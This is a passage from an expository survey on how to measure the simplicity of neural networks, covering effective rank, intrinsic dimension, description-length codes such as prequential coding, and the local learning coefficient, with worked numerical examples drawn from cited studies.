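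Effective rank depends on which matrix is used. The singular values of a Gram matrix built from dot products are the squares of the original singular values, so they are more unequal. For matrix A they would be 100, 1, 1 and 1, and the effective rank would drop from 2.21 to 1.18. Huh and colleagues also leave out the exponential and plot the entropy itself. Their plots for random weights range from 1.0 to 2.2, which corresponds to effective ranks of 2.7 to 9.

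Those plots come from networks with 32 units per layer and 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers. Huh and colleagues drew 4,096 sets of random weights and computed K on 256 random inputs. Effective rank fell as depth grew, both for ReLU networks and for linear networks, which have no activation function.

In a linear network, this happens because multiplying matrices compounds the differences between their singular values. If two matrices each have singular values 10 and 1 along the same directions, their product has singular values 100 and 1, and the effective rank falls from 1.36 to 1.06. The effective rank also tends to fall when the matrices are random and do not share their directions. Huh and colleagues prove that in the limit of infinite width, adding a random layer to a linear network never raises the effective rank of the product.

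Low rank at random weights may be a defect rather than a useful bias. *Batch Normalization Provably Avoids Rank Collapse for Randomly Initialised Deep Networks* describes deep random networks whose representations lose so much rank that they no longer preserve information about the input. Networks with batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activity across a batch of examples, kept a high rank, and their training accuracy dropped only slightly as depth grew to 32 layers.

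Huh and colleagues also trained networks of different depths to zero error on a regression task whose true solution had a known rank. Training moved the networks' effective rank towards the rank of the true solution, but deeper networks still ended with a lower one. Networks with four or eight layers did best on new data. Deeper linear networks also had lower rank when trained with several other optimizers, including one that uses no gradients.

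One experiment separated the effect of depth from that of initialization by starting shallower linear networks from the same low-rank distribution as a 32-layer network. The shallower networks still converged to higher ranks, so the initial rank alone does not determine the final rank. However, the deepest networks did not fit the target fully, and some of their low rank may reflect a poor fit.

The group then tested whether this bias could improve image classifiers. They replaced each layer of a small convolutional network with a product of two linear layers, with no activation function in between. Multiplying the two gives back a single layer, so the change adds depth without enlarging the set of functions the network can express. Test accuracy rose from 57.0% to 61.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 86.9% to 89.1% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, accuracy rose by 1.8 percentage points for the eight-layer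 AlexNet and 0.4 for ResNet18, but fell for ResNet34.

A direct penalty on effective rank barely helped, with accuracies of 57.2% and 86.9% on the two CIFAR datasets. If low rank caused the improvement from the extra layers, the penalty should have helped more, unless it was hard to optimize. The extra layers may help mainly by changing how training proceeds. Huh and colleagues also claim simplicity only for the representations, not for the function.

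### Rank of weights, representations and functions

*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) distinguishes low-rank weights from low-rank representations. The sawtooth network for parity illustrates the difference. Its seven hidden units have the same incoming weights, so the weight matrix has rank 1. But their thresholds differ, so inputs whose bits sum to 1 activate only the first unit, inputs whose bits sum to 2 activate the first two, and so on up to 7. These seven activity patterns are linearly independent, so the representation has algebraic rank 7.

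Weight decay can link the two ranks. When training with weight decay converges, the gradient of the penalty on each weight matrix cancels the gradient of the error, so the matrix is proportional to the error gradient. Each training example contributes a matrix of rank at most 1 to that gradient. If there are ten classes and an earlier layer maps all examples of each class to a single point, the contributions span at most ten directions, so the weight matrix has rank at most 10.

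Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias*, extend this argument to approximate clusters. If an earlier layer's activity forms K clusters with variance V within them, a later weight matrix lies within a distance of

M × V / λ

of some matrix of rank K or less. Here λ is the strength of weight decay, and M limits how sharply the gradient can curve as the activity changes. Tight clusters therefore force the weights close to low rank, which also makes them easy to compress by factorization, but the guarantee weakens as λ shrinks.

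A third kind of rank belongs to the function itself. Jacot (2023), in *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*, starts from the smallest sum of squared weights with which a network of L layers can compute a function f. For large L, this cost is approximately

L × R0(f) + R1(f),

where R0 acts as a rank and R1 measures how irregular the function is. For a linear function with singular values σ_i, the cost is exactly L × Σ σ_i^(2/L). Matrix A costs 26 with two layers, 45.8 with ten and 404.7 with a hundred, which approaches 4L + 4.6. At great depth, each non-zero singular value therefore adds the same main cost whatever its size, so R0 resembles the algebraic rank and not the effective rank.

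For non-linear functions, R0 is at least the Jacobian rank and at most the bottleneck rank. The Jacobian rank is the highest rank the Jacobian reaches at any input. The bottleneck rank is the smallest k for which f can be written as a piecewise linear map from the input to k numbers, followed by a piecewise linear map from those numbers to the output. A network that copies two of its hundred inputs has rank 2 under both definitions. In earlier work, Jacot conjectured that R0 always equals the bottleneck rank.

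A function with a single output has a bottleneck rank of at most 1, because the bottleneck only needs to carry the output itself. The single-bit function, majority, parity and a typical random function therefore all have rank 1. The second term, R1, can differ between them. At any input where the Jacobian's rank equals R0, R1 is at least twice the logarithm of the product of the Jacobian's non-zero singular values. The parity network with flat steps has ramps of slope 2√7, so its R1 is at least 3.3. For the single-bit function, which has slope 1, this lower bound is 0.

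### Intrinsic dimension as the smallest random subspace

"Intrinsic dimension" has two unrelated meanings in this literature. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, use it for the number of adjustable quantities that training needs. A network with D weights normally adjusts all of them. Li and colleagues instead choose a random subspace with d dimensions and train only within it. VITALab (2018), in a summary of the method, writes it as

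θ = θ_0 + P × z,

where θ_0 holds the D initial weights, P is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns, and z holds the d numbers that training adjusts. Li and colleagues raise d slowly, and the intrinsic dimension is the value at which solutions first appear.

Suppose a network has 1,000 weights and solves its task exactly when ten independent linear equations in those weights hold. The solutions form a flat 990-dimensional set. A random nine-dimensional subspace almost surely misses this set, while a random ten-dimensional one almost surely meets it, so the intrinsic dimension is 10. Adding 1,000 weights that do not appear in the equations leaves the intrinsic dimension at 10.

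The measure can also compare unrelated tasks. The blog Nuit Blanche (2018) reports this work's finding that balancing an inverted pendulum is about 100 times easier than classifying MNIST digits. The comparison depends on the network architecture and on what counts as a solution, and it does not give the complexity of the function that ordinary training finds.

### Intrinsic dimension from nearest neighbours

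The other meaning is the dimension of the surface on which a layer's representations lie. A crumpled sheet of paper is still two-dimensional, although each of its points has three coordinates. Researchers estimate the dimension of the representations' surface from the distances between data points.

On a d-dimensional surface, the number of points within distance r grows roughly as r^d. In high dimensions, a slightly larger radius takes in many more points, so the second-nearest neighbour is barely farther away than the nearest. The TwoNN estimator uses this fact. If T_1 and T_2 are the distances from a point to its two nearest neighbours, its estimate at that point is

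1 / ln(T_2 / T_1).

Distances of 1.0 and 1.1 give a dimension of about 10, and distances of 1.00 and 1.01 give about 100. The full method combines the values from all points.

Such estimates are usually far below the number of units. Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018), in *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, estimated 19 dimensions for a ResNet representation with 512 numbers per image. To check the estimate, they trained another network to compress the representation to 19 numbers. Accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes fell from 83.4% to 77.0%. Most of the useful information therefore fits into 19 dimensions. The drop in accuracy means either that some of it does not fit or that the compression was imperfect.

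Ansuini et al. (2019) applied TwoNN to successive layers of image classifiers. The estimated intrinsic dimension rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones. Many researchers have since found the same rise and fall in other networks and interpreted it as the emergence of abstractions.

In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) reproduced the profile in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They fed each language model 10,000 Wikipedia passages and recorded every layer's activity at the last token. Their estimator compares a point's distances to its second and first nearest neighbours, then to its fourth and second, and so on up to its 64th and 32nd. In all three models, the average estimate rose in the early layers and later fell.

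They then prove that the rise cannot be real. Almost all standard layers have a finite Lipschitz constant C, so points within distance r of an input land within distance Cr of its image. In the limit of small r, this means that such a layer cannot raise the dimension. For language models, the true dimension is zero at every layer, because a finite vocabulary and a finite length allow only finitely many inputs, and a finite set of points has dimension zero.

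The theorem concerns infinitely small distances, whereas the estimators work at the distance between neighbouring data points. A strip of paper one metre long and a millionth of a metre wide is two-dimensional, but 10,000 random points on it look like a line. A layer that stretches the strip's width a millionfold makes the same points look two-dimensional. Conversely, as *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) notes, stretching one coordinate of a many-dimensional surface far enough reduces the estimate to one. The estimates may still describe the data usefully at a particular scale, but they do not track its intrinsic dimension.

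Schulte and Rügamer examined the distances themselves to find the cause of the rise. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushes their ratios towards 1. If distances of 1.0 and 1.1 both grow by 1, the TwoNN estimate goes from about 10 to about 20. The number of units could not explain the rise, since every layer had 4,096. The average angle between representations hardly changed. The representations did grow longer from layer to layer, but a uniform expansion would leave the ratios unchanged.

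The von Neumann entropy, which measures how evenly the variance is spread over directions, best matched the nearest-neighbour estimates of intrinsic dimension. It is computed from normalized eigenvalues and equals the logarithm of an effective rank. The entropy and the estimates rose and fell together in the language models and were closely connected in image models too. Estimates of intrinsic dimension may therefore reflect much the same property as effective rank, although the evidence so far is only that their curves look similar.

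### Variance is a poor guide to computation

Measures based on the spread of variance treat a direction with little variance as unimportant. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this assumption. They trained a four-layer network with 32 input bits to give two outputs, one equal to a single input bit and the other to the parity of four other bits. The network computed both perfectly on unseen inputs.

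In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature's value predicts. The share was over 50% for the single bit and around 5% for the parity. If each feature had its own direction, and one direction had ten times as much variance as the other, the participation ratio would be only 1.2, even though the network computes both features equally well.

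In the 2024 study, the network needed the low-variance direction to compute parity. When the researchers kept only the two directions with the most variance, accuracy stayed perfect on the single bit but fell to chance on parity, and it remained there until they restored at least four directions. Shifting the activity along the direction associated with each feature reversed the network's answer for that feature without affecting the other, and parity needed a smaller shift than the single bit.

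Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. Training the network on parity first narrowed the gap, but the single bit still dominated. The rest arises because a parity can be built from simpler steps in many ways, which spreads its variance over several patterns of activity. The gap disappeared when the group both trained the network on parity first and counted all patterns that depend on the four parity bits.

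Simple features do not always take up more variance. ResNets trained to report the colour, texture and shape of a single object represented shape most strongly, although they learned colour faster. In the small networks trained to convergence with the Adam optimizer and dropout, which switches off random units during training, parity took up slightly more variance than the simpler feature. Changing the optimizer can therefore change how variance is distributed even when the network learns the same features.

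Effective rank can also change when the function does not. Suppose a layer has four ReLU units, no two of which are active on the same input, and their activity has overall sizes 10, 1, 1 and 1. These sizes are the singular values of matrix A. Dividing the first unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10 reduces its activity to size 1 and preserves every output. All four singular values are then equal, and the effective rank rises from 2.21 to 4.

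### Simple layers and complicated readouts

A network can compute a very complex function even if one of its layers truly uses only one direction. One example is the network that joins the 128 outputs with line segments in order of the inputs' binary value v. If its first layer computes only v, that layer has rank 1 whether the network computes a constant, parity or a typical random function, because the complexity is in the readout.

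Huh and colleagues measure the rank of the last hidden layer. Only a linear step follows that layer, so the readout can't be complicated, but the earlier layers can be. If the last hidden layer has a single unit that outputs the answer, its rank is 1 whether the answer is one input bit or the parity of seven bits.

Jacot makes a similar point about data with many outputs. A function of bottleneck rank 1 can fit any dataset by placing the inputs at separate points on a line and then sending each point to its output. If the outputs vary in k directions, the curve this function traces must wind through all of them, and R1 grows with the number of examples N as 2(1 − 1/k) ln N. When k = 2, multiplying N by a thousand adds about 6.9 to the cost, while an extra unit of rank adds L. A deep enough network could therefore have smaller weights with the winding curve than with the natural two-dimensional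 solution.

Jacot never observed networks using too few dimensions in experiments. Possible reasons are that R1 grows and that such solutions occupy very narrow minima. Networks more often used too many dimensions, which does less harm because a function of higher rank can closely approximate one of lower rank.

### High rank and robustness

Low rank is not always better. In *The Grokked Illusion*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared two small transformers that add numbers modulo 67. They trained one with AdamW, a standard optimizer, and found the other with a sampling method that favours large regions of weight space. Both had the same total weight norm and answered every test question correctly. But the attention query matrix had an effective rank of 2.2 in the AdamW network and 96.8 in the sampled one.

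The group then made both networks memorize 500 random examples while they continued to train on the original data. Accuracy on the original test questions fell to about 75% for the AdamW network and 95% for the sampled one. When the new examples instead followed an addition rule with a different modulus, accuracy was about 97% and 100%, respectively. "Robustness" here means keeping an old skill while learning something new. The paper cites earlier work that associates low effective rank with resistance to adversarial input changes, so the relationship between effective rank and robustness depends on the kind of robustness.

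The paper suggests that high-rank weights hold richer features that act as a buffer, but acknowledges that the evidence is correlational. The initial ranks come from one network of each kind, and the sampling method may affect forgetting in other ways. The high effective rank of 96.8 may also reflect a lack of learned structure, since a 128 × 128 matrix of independent Gaussian numbers has an effective rank of about 103.

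## Description length of data and model

An intrinsic dimension of 290 means that training had to adjust 290 numbers. It does not measure how many bits it takes to write those numbers down, or how well the resulting network predicts. The minimum description length (MDL) principle measures both in bits. Under this principle, the best model of a dataset is the one that gives the shortest complete description of the data, including the model itself.

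In the usual illustration, Alice and Bob both have the inputs, such as 60,000 images, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they have agreed on a model that assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log2 p bits. This is 1 bit when p is ½, about 0.01 bits when p is 0.99, and 6.6 bits when p is 0.01. The total over all labels is the network's ordinary classification loss, measured in bits.

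Without a model, encoding a label takes log2 10 ≈ 3.32 bits if there are ten equally likely classes. Blier and Ollivier (2018) use this uniform code as their baseline in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*. Encoding the training labels this way takes 199 kbits (thousands of bits) for MNIST and 166 kbits for CIFAR-10.

Random labels, like most truth tables, have no description much shorter than the uniform code. A network that memorizes them perfectly therefore moves the information from the labels to its weights without compressing it.

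### Stating the weights

A two-part code sends the model first and then the labels:

total length = L(θ) − Σ log2 p_θ(y_i | x_i),

where θ stands for the weights and L(θ) is the number of bits used to state them. Computers usually store each weight in 32 bits, so a network with a million weights takes 32 million bits, nearly 200 times the uniform code for CIFAR-10.

Better codes for the weights help, but not enough. Blier and Ollivier cite methods for shrinking trained networks that still need more than 400,000 bits on MNIST and 14 million on CIFAR-10, not counting the labels. The random subspaces of Li and colleagues need far fewer bits. At 32 bits for each adjustable number, 290 dimensions take 9,280 bits on MNIST and 2,900 dimensions take 92,800 bits on CIFAR-10. But these networks reach only 90% and 70% accuracy, and these bit counts also exclude the labels.

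Counting 32 bits for every weight gives an upper limit on a network's description length. Most of those bits specify the weight more precisely than prediction requires, and many different settings of the weights compute the same function, so a code that distinguishes between them is longer than necessary.

A variational code saves bits by stating the weights only roughly. Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution α over the weights, and Alice chooses a narrower distribution β around the weights she has found. The length is

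KL(β ‖ α) + the average cost of the labels when the weights are drawn from β.

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far β departs from α. If α has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for a weight, narrowing the standard deviation to 1/4 takes 1.3 bits, and narrowing it to 1/1000 takes 9.2 bits. A weight that hardly affects the predictions can keep its prior distribution, which requires no bits.

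Blier and Ollivier applied this code to a network with three hidden layers of 200 units on MNIST. With true labels, the weights accounted for about half of the description length. With random labels, the network learned to make uniform predictions and stored no information in its weights, although the same network can memorize random labels when trained with ordinary SGD.

### Sending labels one block at a time

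Prequential ("predictive sequential") coding does not require sending the weights. Alice and Bob agree on an architecture, a training procedure and a random seed. Alice sends the first few labels with the uniform code. Both then train the same network on those labels and use its predictions to code the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far, code another block, and repeat until all the labels are sent.

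Suppose there are 80 labels with two equally common classes, sent in four blocks.

| Block | Labels in block | Labels already used for training | Bits per label | Bits for the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 0.2 | 8 |

The total is 37 bits, compared with 80 for the uniform code. Bob can now train on all 80 labels and obtain exactly the same final network as Alice, without her sending any weights.

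Blier and Ollivier retrained their networks after 8, 16, 32 and so on, doubling up to 32,768 labels on MNIST, and used a similar schedule for CIFAR-10. For each code, they report the network with the shortest total code length.

| Code | MNIST, kbits | MNIST test accuracy | CIFAR-10, kbits | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Variational | 24.1 | 95.5% | 89.0 | 61.6% |
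| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |
| Prequential with switching | 4.05 | 99.5% | 34.6 | 93.3% |

The prequential code for MNIST is 0.021 times as long as the uniform code and uses about 0.07 bits per label. The paper also gives a second set of variational figures, with a code length of 22.2 kbits and 98.2% accuracy on MNIST, and 66.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The variational code is far longer than the prequential code in both sets of figures.

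This is surprising because variational training explicitly minimizes the variational code length, whereas the prequential code uses ordinary training. Blier and Ollivier leave the reason open. The optimization may be imperfect, or the distributions they used for β, which treat all weights as independent, may fit badly. Even an exact Bayesian code might be longer than the prequential one.

Classical theory does not predict such a gap. For a well-behaved statistical model with d parameters, two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes for n labels all take about nH + (d/2) log2 n bits, where H is the unavoidable uncertainty per label. With a million parameters and 50,000 labels, the second term would be 7.8 million bits. Neural networks violate the theory's assumptions, including that different parameters give different functions. The local learning coefficient replaces d/2 in a two-part code for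 such models.

The fourth row of the table adds switching to prequential coding to correct a weakness. A large network trained on very few labels can give high probability to wrong answers, so the early blocks may take more bits than under the uniform code. On CIFAR-10, the best network used fewer bits per label than the uniform code after about 1,000 labels, but its running total stayed higher until about 5,000. With switching, Alice also tells Bob which of several models to use for each block, such as the uniform code at first and a large network later. These choices add very little to the message, and switching shortens the CIFAR-10 total by almost a quarter. Switching between copies of one network trained for different numbers of epochs worked nearly as well, at 34.9 kbits.

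### The area above the final loss

The prequential total covers both the labels and the model. To estimate the model's share, researchers subtract the number of bits needed to send the labels if Bob already had the final network. In the four-block example, if the final network codes the 80 training labels at 0.05 bits each, or 4 bits in total, the remaining 33 bits are the model's share. On a plot of bits per label against the number of labels already sent, this share is the area between the learning curve and a horizontal line at the final loss.

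Under this reading, a model is simple if the learner finds it from few examples. If the code length per label drops to its final level after ten labels, the area is small, however many weights the network has.

Every bit of the prequential code encodes a label, so the code contains no description of the model. Bob can recover the network only because he already has the training procedure. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025) point out in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* that the prequential length is an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of the data only if we add the length of a program for the learner.

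The omission can hide any amount of complexity. If the agreed starting weights already compute seven-bit parity with high confidence, encoding all 128 labels takes almost no bits and the area is close to zero. The same would be true for a typical random function if the starting weights already computed it. Elmoznino and colleagues face this problem when they train the learner itself to minimize prequential length. The learner could memorize a dataset, so they train it on many different tasks at once.

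### What prequential regret bounds

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) try to make this interpretation of the area rigorous in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* They call the area the prequential regret, R, and prove that, under one condition, its average is at least as large as a description length of the trained weights.

A description length requires a probability distribution. The theorem uses T(θ | X), the probability that training ends at the weights θ when the training inputs X are fixed and the labels vary as they would if someone collected them again. If annotators are equally likely to produce any of four labelings, and each labeling leads to different weights, then each set of weights has probability ¼ and a description length of 2 bits.

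For training with a fixed seed, the theorem states that

average R ≥ H_T(θ | X) + average KL(P ‖ Q).

H_T is the average description length of the weights under T, P is the true distribution of the labels, and Q is the distribution the prequential code assigns to them. If training is random, the first term becomes the information the weights carry about the labels. This excludes bits that describe only the random choices made in training.

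The condition requires the final network to give the training labels a probability of at least T(Y | X, θ), the probability of those labels given the inputs and the final weights. The proof replaces the network's probability with this lower bound. Bayes' rule then expresses the bound as a product that includes the factor 1/T(θ | X). The logarithm of this factor is the description length, and the remaining terms average to the KL term.

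Yang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check the condition directly for a real network. It fails if the weights identify the labels almost uniquely, which seems likely with a fixed seed, because changing one label usually changes the final weights at least slightly. The inequality still holds without the condition if R is replaced by the full prequential length, because T(Y | X, θ) is never above 1. R is close to that length when the network fits its training labels well.

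The distribution is the more serious limitation. With a fixed seed, the weights depend only on the inputs and labels, so H_T(θ | X) cannot exceed the uncertainty in the labels given the inputs. If the labels contain no noise, the inputs determine the labels and therefore the weights, so the description length is zero whether the function is constant, parity or a typical random function. The theorem therefore bounds how much the trained weights vary with label noise, not the complexity of the function they compute.

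Yang and colleagues also derive a bound on test error for a random split into m training and n test examples. But the code behind the bound has to specify which split occurred, so the bound must allow for events less probable than any single split. If a labeling is wrong on at least n examples, at least one possible split puts only examples it gets wrong in the test set. The bound therefore never rules out a test error of 100%, whatever the regret.

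Yang and colleagues trained 540 ResNets on subsets of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, varying depth, batch size and weight decay, and compared the networks that had training accuracy above 85%. Regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the generalization gap, whether they measured the gap in loss or in errors. For an estimate of the information that the weights hold about the training set, the correlations were only 0.25 and 0.08. Regret also tracked the gap closely across 99 networks on CIFAR-100, except for three that barely fitted their training data. Those three had negative regret, and a description length cannot be negative.

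Part of this correlation follows from how regret is computed. The prequential code measures the loss on each block before the network trains on it, so every block serves as a small test set. The last of the 40 blocks contains about an eighth of the data, and its code length per label minus the final training loss is already close to the generalization gap. Computing regret requires no separate test set, but it does use data that the network has not yet seen.

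### Predicting when a network changes features

Marty and colleagues used the area to predict that the shortest two-part code switches from a simple feature to a more predictive one at a particular dataset size, since more data can justify a longer model. They then tested whether trained networks change features at that size.

The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit is at least 5. Each image also had a colour and, in some versions, a watermark, a pattern of 32 black or white pixels along one edge. In one experiment, colour predicted the label 75% of the time, while the digit's shape determined it completely. Encoding each label therefore takes 0.81 bits given the colour and none given the shape. If shape took 2,000 more bits to learn than colour, it would give the shorter total description from about 2,500 examples onwards.

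In the other experiment, shape was the simpler feature. The group flipped 15% of the labels, so shape could predict at most 85% of them. The images came from two environments in which the colours had opposite meanings, and the watermark showed which environment an image came from. Colour and watermark together determined the label exactly, but using them required memorizing up to 100 patterns for each environment.

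To estimate the description length of a model that uses each feature, the group shuffled all the other features, trained networks on growing amounts of data and measured the area under the loss curve above the final loss. They included partly trained models as candidates, since a rough idea of a digit's shape takes fewer bits to describe than a precise one. They predicted that networks would rely on the feature with the lowest total description length at each dataset size. They then trained ordinary networks on the full task, shuffled one feature at a time in the test images, and took the feature whose shuffling reduced accuracy most as the one the network relied on.

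Across all configurations, the predicted and observed dataset sizes for the change had a correlation of 0.976, and the points lay close to the line of equality. Networks stopped relying on colour at smaller dataset sizes when it was less reliable, and needed more data to switch to the watermark when there were more patterns to memorize. They moved gradually from one feature to the other, but the theory predicts a jump because each of its candidate models uses only one type of feature.

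The result also shows that more data can help or harm. If colour is an unreliable shortcut, more data helps by moving the network from colour to the digit's shape. But if the images contain a watermark that will be absent in later use, more data moves the network from shape to the watermark, and a smaller training set would have been safer.

This is strong evidence that one can predict competition between features from how fast networks learn each feature alone. It is weaker evidence that networks minimize description length in general, since the description lengths came from learning curves of the same kind of network. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 256 units, because each point on a learning curve requires training a network from scratch.

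### Excess description length

Regret is a flawed measure of what a network has learned, because it can be large even when the network has learned nothing that applies to new examples. When a network memorizes random labels from two classes, encoding each new label takes at least one bit on average, while the final training loss is close to zero, so the regret is as large as the data.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the test loss instead. For n training examples, the excess description length is

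EDL = prequential length − n × (final loss per label on new data).

If the final network in the four-block example has an average loss of 0.1 bits per label on new data, the EDL is 37 − 8 = 29 bits, compared with a regret of 33. With random labels, the prequential length and the subtracted term both average about n bits, so the EDL is close to zero. The EDL can be negative if training makes the network worse on new data, for instance by making it confidently wrong. Donoway and colleagues prove that the average EDL is never negative when no training step increases the expected loss on new data.

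An earlier measure, surplus description length, subtracts the lowest loss that any network of the given kind could reach. That loss is unknown for most real tasks, whereas a test set is enough to estimate EDL.

EDL is intended for fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing language model further on a narrower task. Better performance afterwards may mean that the model has acquired a new ability, or that the examples only brought out one it already had. If ten candidate rules each predict a different answer to one question, a single example takes 3.3 bits to encode and identifies the rule, so later examples take almost none. Donoway and colleagues expect EDL per example to fall steadily as data grow when the ability is already present, and to rise at first when the model has to learn it. They support this with simplified models of learning and refer to separate experiments for the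 empirical test.

EDL depends on how common each kind of input is. A rule that saves one bit on 1% of inputs adds only about 0.01 bits per example, however complex the rule is. The model may also learn the output format before the task, which can produce an early peak in EDL. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

### Epiplexity

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same split between model and data to measure the information in a dataset instead of the complexity of a network. An observer with limited computing power uses the model that gives the shortest total description of model and data within that limit. Epiplexity is the information in this model, and time-bounded entropy is the information in the data that the model cannot predict.

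A smooth colour gradient has low entropy and low epiplexity because it is simple and predictable. A file of randomly generated keys has high entropy but low epiplexity because there is almost nothing to learn from it. Photographs of animals have higher epiplexity because a model can learn a lot of reusable structure from them.

Epiplexity differs from measures based on the shortest program because it limits the observer's computation. A short program can generate the output of a good pseudorandom generator, so that output has low Kolmogorov complexity. But an observer without the seed cannot feasibly predict it, so nearly all of it counts as entropy. The observer's model can also contain more structure than the program that generated the data. For example, the rules of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, are very short, but an observer who cannot simulate every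 step may do best by learning the shapes that emerge and how they move.

Finzi and colleagues give a quick estimate of epiplexity, which is the area under the training loss curve and above the final loss. A more rigorous estimate adds up the KL divergences between a teacher network and a student network. They often consider high complexity desirable because structure learned from one dataset may be useful for another task. They caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model has extracted, not whether that structure will be relevant.

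### The same function, different totals

All these lengths depend on choices, such as block size, that can change without changing the final function. If Alice sends the 80 labels in two blocks of 40, the first block takes 40 bits and the second still takes 8. The total rises from 37 bits to 48 and the regret from 33 to 44, although Bob ends up with the same network.

The training procedure also affects the code length. Blier and Ollivier obtained different code lengths from the same architecture when they added data augmentation and batch normalization. Donoway and colleagues note that a high learning rate may produce a better final network but make early predictions worse, which raises the prequential length. They recommend keeping the algorithm and the order of the examples fixed in comparisons, or averaging over several orders. The order of the data can also change what there is to learn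 from it. Finzi and colleagues cite evidence that language models learn English better from left to right than in reverse.

The description length of seven-bit parity can depend heavily on the learner. A learner that considers only the 128 parities of subsets of the bits, all equally likely at first, needs exactly 7 bits to encode the whole truth table. A network that does no better than chance on unseen inputs may need 128 bits or more. Averaged over all functions of seven bits, no learner can use fewer than 128 bits.

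With an exact Bayesian learner, the description length doesn't depend on label order or block size. The learner starts from the function prior P(f) and rules out functions as the labels arrive. Sent one at a time, the labels of a complete truth table take −log2 P(f) bits in total, because the successive probabilities multiply to P(f). About one in 30,000 of the random LSTMs in Bhattamishra and colleagues' experiment computed five-bit parity, which corresponds to 15 bits for its 32-bit table. None of their 10 million random transformers did, so the length for transformers is probably more than 21 bits. The description length of parity therefore depends on the architecture, even with an ideal procedure.

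## Parameter volume and the local learning coefficient

The function prior P(f) counts every setting of the weights that computes f, anywhere in weight space. A trained network is one setting, and the region around it that works about equally well may be large or small. If that region fills a millionth of the weight space, about 20 bits are enough to specify it, because 2^20 is about a million. A solution is simple in this sense if its weights can be specified roughly without harming performance.

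The size of the region depends on how much extra loss one allows. Let V(c) be the volume of weights near the trained weights w* whose loss is at most c above the loss at w*. Under fairly general smoothness conditions, this volume shrinks as

V(c) ~ c^λ

when c goes to zero, apart from a constant factor and powers of log(1/c). The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions.

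### One weight, two losses

If a network has a single weight w and loss w², the loss is at most c when w lies between −√c and √c. This interval has length 2c^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2c^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. For c = 0.0001, the lengths are 0.02 and 0.2.

Making c sixteen times smaller shrinks the first interval by a factor of four, which takes two more bits of precision, and the second by a factor of two, which takes one more bit. The LLC is therefore the number of extra bits needed each time the allowed loss halves.

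If the loss curves upwards in all d directions, λ is d/2. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ, so a network with two weights and loss w1² has λ = 1/2, not 1. The doubling-and-halving trick leaves λ unchanged because it multiplies V(c) by the same factor for every c.

Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, notes that exact values are known only for special cases, such as deep linear networks. For other networks, researchers estimate λ by sampling. Starting from w*, an algorithm takes gradient steps with added noise, so that it should visit weights w with a probability proportional to

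exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

Here L is the average loss on n examples, β sets how strongly high loss repels the walk, and γ is the strength of a tether to w*. The estimate is

nβ × (average loss during the walk − loss at w*).

Without the tether, the average loss is 1/(2nβ) for w² and 1/(4nβ) for w⁴, which gives the correct values of 1/2 and 1/4.

### Compressing language models

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect the LLC to two-part codes. The sender and receiver agree on a finite grid of models. A model's code length is the logarithm of the ratio between the total volume of weight space and the volume of weights that give nearly the same predictions. A finer grid fits the data slightly better but lengthens each model's code, and the best spacing shrinks as 1/n. With this spacing, the whole message exceeds the ideal code by about λ log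 n, with λ in place of the classical d/2.

With a million examples, each unit of λ adds about 20 bits to the description length. The proof assumes that the examples are independent and that the network can represent the true distribution exactly. The group calls the independence assumption a severe weakness for language.

Practical compression does not use this code, so the group gives a less formal argument for rounding. If a rounding cell may be no larger than the region of acceptable weights, the bits needed per weight are about

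(λ/d) × log2(1/ε),

where ε is the tolerated rise in loss.

To test the link, they used Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text in the same order. The models had 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and they used copies saved between steps 2,000 and 90,000 of training. For rounding, they found the smallest number of evenly spaced values that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. They tested the other methods in similar ways.

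| Compression or disturbance | Relation to the estimated LLC |
|---|---|
| Rounding, with the range of values chosen to minimize the loss | A higher LLC requires more values, and the relation is linear over long stretches of training (R² of at least 0.98) |
| Rounding, with the range set by the largest weight | Same direction, but worse linear fits |
| Replacing weight matrices with low-rank products | Mostly the same direction, but flat late in training for the largest model |
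| Noise in proportion to each weight | Tolerance mostly falls as the LLC rises |
| Noise of equal size on all weights | No simple relation, probably because the weights change size during training |
| Removing attention heads, then retraining | Curves too irregular to compare |

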